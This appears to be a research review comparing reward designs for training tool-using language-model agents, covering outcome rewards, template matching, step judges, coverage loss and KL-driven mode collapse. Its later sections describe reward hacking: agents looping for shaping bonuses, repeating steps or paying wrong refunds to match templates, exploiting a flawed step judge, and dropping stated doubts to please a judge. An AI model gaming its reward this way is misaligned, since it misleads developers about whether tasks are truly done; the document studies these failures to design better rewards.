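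Kulkarni and colleagues compared rewards directly, keeping the model and training method the same. Their benchmark, DepthBench, has 163 simulated tools and 1,710 requests that each need zero to six tool calls. A request needs zero calls when no available tool can help, which the agent should recognise. A request for nearby Mexican restaurants that are open now needs five: get the location, list the restaurants, filter by cuisine, get the time and filter by opening hours. The 766 test requests shared no tools with the 944 training requests, so every tool in the test was unfamiliar.

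The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with each of three rewards:

- The outcome reward checked only the format and the final answer.
- Qian and colleagues' ToolRL reward compared the agent's calls with a reference trajectory.
- Their own reward, TIER, had a maximum of 10 points before rescaling. It gave 1 point for a readable format, up to 3 for valid tool names, argument names and data types, 1 if every call ran, and 5 for the correct answer.

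Under TIER, an agent loses a quarter of a point for each wrong argument name or data type. Kulkarni and colleagues gave the answer half the points because the model learned to make valid calls that produced wrong answers when the answer had a lower weight.

The model was also trained with parts of TIER removed. The table shows the percentage of correct solutions, along with results for the original model with three worked examples in its prompt.

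| Calls needed | Outcome reward | ToolRL | TIER without the execution check | TIER without the validity checks | Full TIER | No training, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0 | 92.2 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 88.2 |
| 1 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 95.2 | 87.3 | 99.4 | 85.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 97.9 | 72.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 100.0 | 59.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 24.4 | 22.2 | 2.2 | 93.3 | 69.6 |
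| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 | 57.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 | 50.3 |

The overall averages are possible only if the test had ten requests at each of the two greatest depths, so 90% means nine out of ten. Even with so few requests, a difference of nine to zero is too large to be explained by which requests were chosen.

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the outcome reward's failure to a lack of feedback, since it treats almost every failed attempt alike. This is plausible because the untrained model, without examples, solved no requests that needed two or more calls, so training had almost no successes to reinforce. But with three examples in the prompt, the same model solved between half and three-quarters of those requests. An outcome reward might have worked if training had started from that success rate. The experiment therefore shows that the outcome reward fails when the model almost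 never succeeds at the start, which is a narrower finding than failure on long tasks.

The TIER paper explains ToolRL's collapse differently, arguing that ToolRL punishes valid alternatives to its reference trajectory and that these become more common as tasks get longer. The paper's own results cast doubt on this. TIER without the execution check has no reference trajectory and accepts every valid route, yet it did about as well as ToolRL on tasks with two to four calls and also scored zero on tasks with five or six.

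The missing execution check is another possible cause, because ToolRL's reward doesn't test whether calls run either. This explanation is also incomplete, because a correct answer usually requires the calls to run and the check adds only one point in ten. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that the parts work only in combination. Without the validity checks, for example, the model learned to send most requests to a few tools that reliably ran.

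Timing may also have affected the results. With the full reward and standard GRPO, progress stalled from about step 100 to step 350, then rose sharply after step 400. Runs with the weaker rewards might have been stuck before a similar jump, and the paper reports only one result for each of those rewards.

Separate results for each type of request would test the explanation better. In some requests, each call needs the output of the one before, so only one order is possible. In others, such as filtering restaurants by cuisine and rating, either order works. If ToolRL fails because it penalizes alternatives, it should do well on the requests with a fixed order, but the paper doesn't give this breakdown.

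Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, which has different tools and longer conversations.

| Model | Overall | Multi-turn tasks | Recognising that no tool is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3 | 33.4 | 79.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.5 | 19.3 | 90.3 |
| ToolRL | 37.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Outcome reward | 66.3 | 34.0 | 83.6 |
| Full TIER | 68.9 | 39.1 | 87.7 |

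Training with the outcome reward improved results slightly here, while training with ToolRL made them much worse. The ToolRL model tried to call a tool almost every time, although it had correctly called none on 92% of the zero-call requests in DepthBench.

This may not be typical of ToolRL. Qian and colleagues reached 53.0% on the leaderboard with the same kind of reward, a much smaller Qwen model and different training examples. On NestFUL, another test of linked tool calls, Kulkarni and colleagues' ToolRL model solved 47.6% of tasks and the TIER model solved 68.4%. The ToolRL model can therefore chain calls, so its zeros on DepthBench are probably due partly to the benchmark.

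The simulated tools always responded the same way, and each training task was a single request. DepthBench used different tools for training and testing, but as far as the paper describes, it didn't separate the tasks by number of calls, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained on short chains could handle longer ones.

### Combining a reference with a result check

*EnvFactory* adds a check of the final state to its trajectory match, because neither is reliable alone. A valid run can differ from the reference in more than the order of its look-ups, for example by asking for a different number of search results. Look-ups leave the database unchanged, so checking its final state can't show whether the agent made them. The full reward also deducts points for unnecessarily long sequences:

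R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length

R_traj scores the match with the reference calls, R_state compares the final databases, and P_length is the length penalty. The weight α balances the two checks, and γ scales the penalty. The reference also marks arguments whose values don't affect correctness.

The researchers trained with five values of α and tested the results on the Berkeley leaderboard. Weighting the two checks equally gave the best peak accuracy, 41.4%, and using either one alone did worse. They kept γ fixed, so the experiment did not test whether the length penalty helps.

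The database check is also a weak outcome reward, because an agent that does nothing passes it when a customer only asks for information. τ-bench avoids this by also checking the agent's messages. So the poor result for the database check alone doesn't show that a complete outcome reward would need a reference trajectory.

The combined reward helped less reliably in unfamiliar conversations. The table shows scores on τ²-bench for Qwen models of three sizes. For the last two columns, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on demonstrations.

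| Model size | Untrained | Combined reward alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-tuning, then combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.6 | 18.3 | 15.6 | 15.1 |
| 4 billion | 25.3 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | 32.3 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 33.7 |

Kulkarni and colleagues agree with *EnvFactory* that a reward that uses information about the steps can work better than one that only checks the result. They disagree about whether that information should come from a reference trajectory. Comparing TIER alone with TIER plus a partial match to the reference trajectory would show whether the reference helps when the agent already gets feedback on validity and execution.

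### Making the template wrong by degrees

None of these studies varies the quality of the template while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this with a simulated refund desk, starting with a template that is right for every task and then making it wrong in 10%, 25% and 50% of tasks. Some errors would be harmless, such as an unnecessary look-up, while others would omit a required check or lead to the wrong refund.

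At each level of template error, they would train three copies of the same agent: one by fine-tuning on demonstrations that follow the template, one by rewarding its own attempts for matching the template, and one by rewarding both the match and the result. A fourth copy would be rewarded only for the result, which template errors can't affect. All copies would start from a model that sometimes succeeds, to avoid the cold start in DepthBench. The tests would use tasks of 5 to 40 steps, with and without a rule change announced in the prompt.

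If compounding errors are the main problem, the fine-tuned copy should fall behind as tasks get longer, even with a perfect template. If punishing valid alternatives is the main problem, the template-match copy should do well wherever the template is right and only one route exists, however long the task is. Comparing the template-match and outcome-rewarded copies at different levels of template error would show how wrong a template can be before matching it works worse than rewarding results.

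To test for shortcuts, the researchers would also vary how often the policy check matters in training. If every customer in training is owed a refund, the outcome-rewarded copy should be the most likely to stop checking the policy and to fail on customers with expired refunds.

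## What each reward does to new and varied solutions

An agent on an unfamiliar task may need a solution that nobody has shown it. Supporters of outcome rewards say their method leaves room for such solutions, and often call this creativity. That term does not distinguish between two kinds of loss. An agent can miss a good solution that the template's author did not foresee, or it can lose variety, solving problems in fewer ways than it could before training. A reward can prevent one of these losses and still cause the other.

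Rewarding a template match discourages solutions the developer didn't foresee, even when the match is added to an outcome reward. Suppose the shop gives its agent a new tool that looks up an order, checks the policy and pays the refund in one call. An agent that verifies the customer, uses the new tool and confirms the refund shares two steps with the template ABCDE, so its similarity ratio is 2 × 2 / 8 = 0.50. If the reward is one point for a correct refund plus half the similarity ratio, the short route scores 1.25 and the old route 1.50. An outcome reward alone would give both routes the same score. In a GRPO group that contains both, training on the combined reward makes the short route less likely, although it works just as well.

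### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The board game Go provides a natural experiment because the AI company DeepMind built some programs that started from human games and one that learned only by playing itself.

The original AlphaGo's network first learned to predict human experts' moves, and reinforcement learning then adjusted it to win. The program also searched ahead during play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Google, DeepMind's owner, estimated that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. It gave the same estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

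The program that played Move 37 had learned from human games, though the move is sometimes presented as a triumph of learning without human examples. Starting with imitation therefore doesn't rule out new solutions if later training rewards winning. A program that only imitated people would have played the move about once in 10,000 tries.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without human games. It started with random moves and received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It searched ahead from each position, and its network learned to predict both the moves the search preferred and the eventual winner. The improved network then guided the search in the next games.

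After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. Better network design explains part of that result. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. This comparison is closer because Master used the same network design and learning algorithm but started from human games. Master also used some hand-designed features, so the human games may not account for the whole difference.

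Silver and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human moves. This network chose the expert's move in 60.4% of test positions and predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within its first 24 hours of training, so ranking the two programs by how often they matched expert moves would have put the weaker player first.

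AlphaGo Zero first rediscovered common human corner sequences and later favored previously unknown variations. It also learned about "ladders", a kind of capture that can run across the board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

Go is an unusually favourable case for outcome rewards. The rules determine the winner exactly, and a lost practice game uses up only computing power. Every game has a winner, so even random play produces successes to learn from. AlphaGo Zero also explored deliberately by adding random noise at the start of each search. The noise made up a quarter of the weight given to each possible move, so the program could try moves that its network rated poorly.

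DeepMind compared an agent rewarded for winning with one trained by supervised learning to imitate human moves. It did not train an agent that was rewarded for matching human moves, so the experiment doesn't directly test rewards for following expected steps.

### What many attempts reveal

Most evidence about lost variety comes from language models that solve mathematics problems. Researchers let a model try each problem many times, before and after training, and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

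pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is 1%, pass@1 is 1%, pass@100 is 63% and pass@256 is 92%.

A model can improve on single attempts while solving fewer problems given many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 70%, but its average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 70%.

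In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in models trained with outcome rewards on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models matched or overtook them when both had many attempts. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems. The new problems are 821 others from the same collection.

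| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trade-off worsened as training continued. On the new problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8, or about seven problems. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The loss in pass@256 also depended on the algorithm. Of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, three finished slightly above the original model's 69.1%.

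Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. On the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, of which the original had solved 19. They conclude that the training made existing solutions more frequent but did not add fundamentally new ones.

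Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's score, because every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000 and the model had up to 1,024 attempts. So Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found valid reasoning for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

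Imitation had the opposite effect in one comparison. A model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed the original model at every number of attempts. Copying a stronger model gave it solutions it had lacked, whereas copying human moves produced a weaker Go player than learning from wins did. Whether demonstrations narrow an agent's options depends on their content and on what the agent could already do.

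Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve, which researchers call its coverage, but not how many ways it can solve each one. An agent with a single method that always works has a perfect pass@k even though its solutions don't vary.

### Lost solutions and hidden gains

Later work largely accepts these measurements but disputes what they mean. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most training updates go to problems where pass@256 has no room to rise. If about one attempt in eight succeeds, pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. More training on that problem can improve single attempts, but it also concentrates the model's output on the solutions it already produces most often.

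Some problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary outcome training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. Some of the apparent gains could be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256.

In another, more convincing experiment, they trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Training could only make the failed attempts less likely, which left more probability for untried answers. Standard GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

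The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives most weight to problems with no successes and ignores those the model often solves. The table compares it with the original model and a basic outcome-reward method.

| Benchmark | Original, pass@1 | BBG, pass@1 | Original, pass@256 | Basic outcome reward, pass@256 | BBG, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
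| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva Math | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG kept the original model's coverage while improving single attempts. The evidence that it added coverage is weaker, since it gained only three problems on AIME and less than one on Minerva Math. BBG also gives successes less weight than failures, and that change alone recovered about half of the loss on OlympiadBench. Stopping training early also helped preserve coverage. Averaged over OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, continuing from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

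*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers an explanation for why a trained model stops solving some problems that the original could solve. It argues that if training on one question had no effect on the others, a trained model should never solve fewer training questions than the original. In practice, once the model settles on particular answers to questions it has solved, its answers to unsolved questions also become less varied. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends treating problems differently by difficulty, because a model benefits from concentrating on fewer answers to easy problems but needs variety on those at the edge of its ability.

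Another reply is that training has to run longer. *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, reported that extended training could increase coverage. This seems to contradict Yue and colleagues, whose model lost coverage as training went on. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the two results with an experiment on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then continued with GRPO, rewarding correct answers.

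The pretrained network lost coverage, while one that started GRPO from random weights did not. Concentrating on rare digits raised the pretrained network's coverage at first, but coverage later fell as the network forgot the common ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that prolonged training can widen coverage where the original model is weak and has little to forget. In subjects the model already knows well, such as mathematics, forgetting can outweigh the gains. A digit classifier is a very simple stand-in for a language model, but Nguyen and colleagues report a similar trade-off between easy and hard reasoning problems.

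Even longer training needs some successes to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned progression of problems, called a curriculum, can enable a model to solve problems that its original version could not.

These replies weaken the claim that outcome rewards can't produce new abilities. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured seem to come largely from how common training methods choose problems and sample attempts. Their models also had at most 32 billion parameters and solved each problem without ongoing interaction with an environment, so the results don't establish a limit for larger models or agents that use tools.

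### Why a KL penalty may not preserve variety

A penalty for moving away from a reference policy may not protect variety, even though the reference policy still has its full range of solutions. When Yue and colleagues added such a penalty with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often has a best policy that concentrates on few solutions. Dividing the formula for the best policy at one response, x, by the same formula at another, y, gives

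π*(x) / π*(y) = π_ref(x) / π_ref(y) · exp((r(x) − r(y)) / β)

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds between the responses don't change. In the earlier example, if the routine path and the rare one both produced a correct refund, the best policy would keep the reference policy's 99-to-1 ratio for every value of β, so weakening the penalty wouldn't make the rare path more common.

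When β is small, even a slight difference in reward gives nearly all the probability to the higher-scoring answer. With β at 0.001, a difference of 0.1 multiplies that answer's odds over the other by about 10⁴³. So if a judge scored two good answers 0.8 and 0.9, training would in practice eliminate the first.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every response that the reference policy could produce keeps some probability. The two results are compatible because a response with a probability of one in 10⁴³ is still possible, though it will almost certainly never be sampled.

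With a pass-or-fail reward, the formula's best policy raises the odds of every correct response relative to every wrong one, so it is at least as likely as the original model to solve each training problem. Any loss of coverage on those problems, seen as a fall in pass@k, therefore has to come from the training process rather than the formula, because training uses limited samples and changes weights that all problems share.

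Sampling favours common solutions. Suppose 20% of attempts follow one correct route and 5% follow another. A group of eight attempts has an 83% chance of including the common route and a 34% chance of including the rare one. Training therefore reinforces the common route more often, which makes it more common in the next group. The ideal policy would keep the four-to-one ratio between the routes, but training can widen it.

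GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards of good responses, meaning those whose reward is above a chosen threshold. Their method finds the good response that the reference policy is most likely to produce, then gives less likely good responses a bonus of β times the difference in log-probability. Among good responses, this cancels the penalty's preference for familiar ones. In the refund example with β at 0.1, the rare path gets a bonus of 0.46, and the best policy then takes the two paths equally often. They report better quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules. If the reward is faulty, the bonus would also promote a rare response that exploits the fault.

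Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, so that a success the agent reaches 1% of the time counts 99 times as much as one it reaches 99% of the time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes the collapse to the direction in which the standard objective measures divergence, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) modifies GRPO by adding an approximation of the divergence in the opposite direction. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that penalties in either direction fail to preserve several strategies. GX-Chen and colleagues also find that the direction matters less than the strength of the penalty and the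 size of the reward differences.

### Variety under step judges and templates

Few experiments have measured variety under process rewards. One of them, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to analyse data by writing and running code. One version received only an outcome reward, while the other received a reward based half on the outcome and half on a step judge's average score.

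With the outcome reward alone, the model's entropy fell to about 0.12 and its pass@3 did not rise. With the judge, entropy stayed at about 0.18 and pass@3 rose. Higher entropy can reflect differences in wording as well as in method. Pass@3 uses only three attempts, too few to show whether rare solutions survive.

The design of the judge probably matters, because a judge that punishes every error could discourage exploration as much as a template does. When an agent guesses a column name in an unfamiliar file and gets an error, it may learn from the message what to try next. Existing step judges often gave such steps very low scores, even when the agent recovered and reached the right answer. The judge in this experiment could run code itself, and it was trained to give 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error the agent could correct, and 0 for one it could not.

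*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that step-level rewards maintained variety, with test accuracy 12.9% higher than with GRPO. The rewards came from the model being trained, so the result is weak evidence about rewards from outside judges.

No published experiment appears to have counted the different routes an agent uses after it is trained to match a template. The nearest evidence concerns the form of the output. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that training a model to follow a format improves scores on some structured tests but reduces variety. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* also finds less variety after one kind of training that uses demonstrations. A format restricts a model much less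 than a sequence of actions does, so neither result shows how much variety a template would remove.

The matching rule limits that variety. The five refund steps have 120 possible orders. Exact match gives full marks to one of them, a rule that A and C must come before D accepts 40, and the any-order rule accepts all 120. An agent trained with the second rule may still settle on one of the 40 permitted orders, for the same reasons outcome-trained models lose variety.

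### When less variety is better

A bank doesn't want its agent to find new ways of handling a disputed transaction that omit a legally required notice. Variation in whether the agent sends the notice is a defect, and a reward that removes it is working as intended. The agent might still benefit from varying how it explains the notice. Precedence rules can enforce the required step without restricting the rest.

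Reliability is another reason to accept less variety. A customer needs the first attempt to work, so pass@256 has little value at a service desk. An agent that succeeds on 90% of requests handles four in a row correctly only 66% of the time. Raising its success rate to 99% increases that to 96%, even if it now uses only one method.

Losing variety matters more when someone can make many attempts and recognise the best one. A programmer can run tests on 100 proposed fixes, and a chemist can screen many candidate molecules. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) says that Move 37 signalled that AI techniques were ready for real-world scientific problems. In such work, one unusual success can be worth many failures, as long as the failures use few resources and a reliable test can identify the success. MONA, the later version of Ought's idea, trades some novel strategies for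 safety, and this loss matters more in research than in handling refunds.

### Counting the routes

Pass@k and entropy can't show whether templates reduce useful variety, because neither counts distinct methods. A better experiment would use a simulated travel desk where an agent can handle each request by several valid methods. The designers would leave one of the best methods out of the template and the demonstrations. That method should produce a measurably better result, such as a lower fare, because an outcome reward would otherwise score it no higher than the others.

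Researchers would start with an agent that finds the omitted route about once in 1,000 attempts, then train a copy on each of five rewards: an outcome reward, a full template match, precedence rules plus the outcome, a step judge, and an outcome reward with a KL penalty. The untrained agent would find the route about 160 times in 10,000 groups of 16 attempts, so each reward could reinforce it. If the route receives a reward of 1 and all others receive 0.5, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 would take the route about 13% of the time.

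The researchers would record how often each trained agent takes the omitted route and how many valid routes it uses. They would calculate the number of routes as the exponential of the entropy over routes, because a simple count would treat a route used once the same as one used constantly. Three routes used equally often count as 3, while a split of 98%, 1% and 1% counts as about 1.1. They would need a separate score for violations of required steps, so that an agent gets no credit for variety when it skips an identity check.

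## How agents exploit each reward

An agent that is free to find new solutions can also find new ways to earn reward without solving the task. Agents can exploit templates, step judges and outcome checks in different ways, and some of these exploits matter only after long training.

### Riding in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a similar failure in robot football, where a robot given a bonus for getting the ball can learn to touch it repeatedly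 and never try to score.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for the final move into the goal. The table shows the effect of adding a bonus of 3 for moving forward, and then of also deducting 3 for moving back.

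| Reward | Move forward | Move back | Forward and back again | Direct route to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Bonus of 3 forward | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Bonus of 3 forward, loss of 3 back | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the one-sided bonus, an agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so without a time limit it never has a reason to finish. If moving back loses as much as moving forward gains, the bonuses in a loop add up to zero, and the agent again loses 2 points per loop.

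Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how close the agent is to finishing. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In the example γ is 1 and the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. The rule also works with discounting. If γ is 0.9, moving from a potential of 0 to a potential of 3 earns 2.7. Moving back costs 3, but this happens one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the loop still earns nothing.

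The same cancellation happens over a whole attempt. Each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. After T moves, what remains is

total bonus = γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, the total shaping reward is −Φ(start) whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

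Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a potential-based bonus can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A poorly chosen potential can still slow learning, as Parr points out, but it can't change which policy is best. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. Experience can later correct those estimates.

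### Why template bonuses lack this protection

An adherence reward usually adds points for an expected step and deducts nothing for extra steps. If the shop's reward adds 0.2 for every identity check in the log, an agent can raise its score by verifying the same customer ten times. The similarity ratio prevents this because it can't exceed 1 and it falls when the agent adds steps. Other rules have a cap but don't deduct for added steps. For example, Lee and colleagues rewarded fitness alone, and their model's reasoning grew longer.

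A cap stops the agent from collecting points forever, but the bonus can still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the shop's reward is 1 point for a correct refund plus half the similarity ratio, and the template lists only event names. An agent has verified the customer, found the order and checked the policy, but can't work out the amount. If it stops and hands the case to a colleague, its log is ABC and it earns 0.375. If it pays an amount that is certain to be wrong and confirms it, its log is ABCDE and it earns 0.5. Training on this reward teaches the agent to complete the expected steps even when the refund will be wrong, whereas an outcome reward would be zero in both cases.

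A designer could rewrite the template as a potential, for example by letting Φ rise by 0.1 for each expected step completed and return to zero when the attempt ends. In a similar task from Klassen's slides, an agent must collect four numbered flags in order before reaching the goal, and the potential depends on how many flags it has collected. Repeating a step earns nothing because it doesn't change the count.

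With this protection, the bonus can no longer make a step matter in its own right. An agent that skips the identity check and still leaves the database correct ends with the same total reward as an agent that verified the customer. The theorem also preserves whichever policy is best under the outcome reward, even if that policy is a hack. A developer who wants the identity check for its own sake has to change which policy is best, and then has no general guarantee against side effects.

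The other drawback is that the bonus doesn't help plain GRPO. All the attempts in a group start in the same situation, so they all receive the same total bonus, and subtracting the group average removes it. The bonus helps only algorithms that assign credit to individual steps. The bonus also can't rank failed attempts by how far they got, which was the main reason to use step rewards when every attempt fails. If the developer lets failed attempts keep their partial credit, GRPO has something to learn from, but the theorem no longer applies.

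### Judges that prefer fluent mistakes

A trained step judge makes mistakes, and an agent trained on its scores by reinforcement learning learns to exploit them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *RSPO* using WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent searches for a product that meets a customer's requirements. They trained a judge to score each step between −1 and 1, so that the scores in a recorded attempt added up to its final reward. Then they trained a shopping agent, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the judge's scores alone. The agent's average score from the judge rose steadily throughout training, but its share of successful purchases rose at first and then fell.

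DeepSeek gave this kind of exploitation as one reason for abandoning step judges. The judge here was trained on real results, so its scores were probably reasonable for attempts like those in its training data. As the agent changed, its attempts became less like that data, and nothing in the agent's reward indicated that the scores no longer predicted success.

A mathematics example shows what such a mistake looks like. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem that asks for the largest possible value of

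(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²)

for positive numbers w, x, y and z. The answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 0.75. Its solution was well organised and used plausible inequalities, and the judge gave it 0.736 out of 1. The scoring method also penalised sudden changes in the judge's confidence between neighbouring steps, but this didn't help, because the judge was steadily confident about the wrong solution.

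### Paying for conduct only when the answer earns credit

One way to limit the damage is to make the judge's bonus depend on the result. Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, trained a model that answers questions with a search engine and a code interpreter. Its reward was

- −1 if the output had the wrong format
- 0 if the format was right but the answer earned no credit
- the answer score plus α times the judge's score if the answer earned some credit.

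The weight α controls the size of the bonus, negative judge scores count as zero, and a cap limits the total. A fluent solution therefore gets no reward for fluency if its answer is worthless.

A wrong answer can pass the gate because the answer score is an F1 score based on the words shared with the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "Pierre Curie", half the words match, so the answer scores 0.5 and the bonus becomes available.

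In the paper's ablation, removing the judge's bonus lowered the average over four benchmarks from 35.0 to 29.0. Most of that difference comes from the 2024 AIME, where correct answers fell from seven to one out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, the average fell from 38.8 to 37.5. The scores without the bonus are also identical to those for a standard two-stage baseline, described as training without repaired demonstrations. The comparison may therefore also include the effect of those demonstrations.

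The judge's training data is another concern. Gong and colleagues trained it to prefer repaired trajectories over the originals, and each repair had to pass a quality test that deducted points for words such as "maybe", "perhaps" or "recheck". A judge trained on such pairs could learn to reward confident wording, and a model could then raise its score by leaving out its doubts. The gate limits this problem to answers that earn credit but doesn't remove it.

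When several of a refund agent's attempts leave the database correct, the gate can favour those in which the agent also told the customer the truth, provided the judge can tell. A plain outcome reward can't do this. But if every attempt at a hard task fails, all those in the right format earn 0, and the agent again has nothing to learn from.

### Comparing wrong answers with each other

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues let an attempt with a correct answer keep its full judge score. An attempt with a wrong answer gets its judge score minus the average score of all the wrong attempts at that problem. In the example above, the wrong attempts averaged 0.643, so the fluent solution's bonus falls from 0.736 to 0.093.

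This bonus is added to the ordinary GRPO score, which compares outcomes across attempts. Suppose the bonus has a weight of 1 and four of eight attempts are correct, so that after rescaling each correct attempt scores +1 and each wrong one −1. Without centring, the fluent wrong solution scores −0.26 in total, and training barely discourages it. Centring lowers its score to −0.91, so training discourages it more strongly.

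If all eight attempts fail, the outcome comparison contributes nothing. Uncentred scores are all positive, so they would make every wrong attempt more likely. Centred scores average zero, so training favours the attempts the judge scores highest. Unlike the gate, this lets the model learn from failures. But the fluent solution still gets a bonus of 0.093 in such a group, so on problems the model never solves, the judge's scores determine what it learns.

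Centring changes the average update, although Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe it as only reducing noise. The term it removes would average zero over all attempts, but it covers only the wrong ones. On average, that term pushes the model towards wrong answers, so removing it pushes the model away from them, which is what the developers want.

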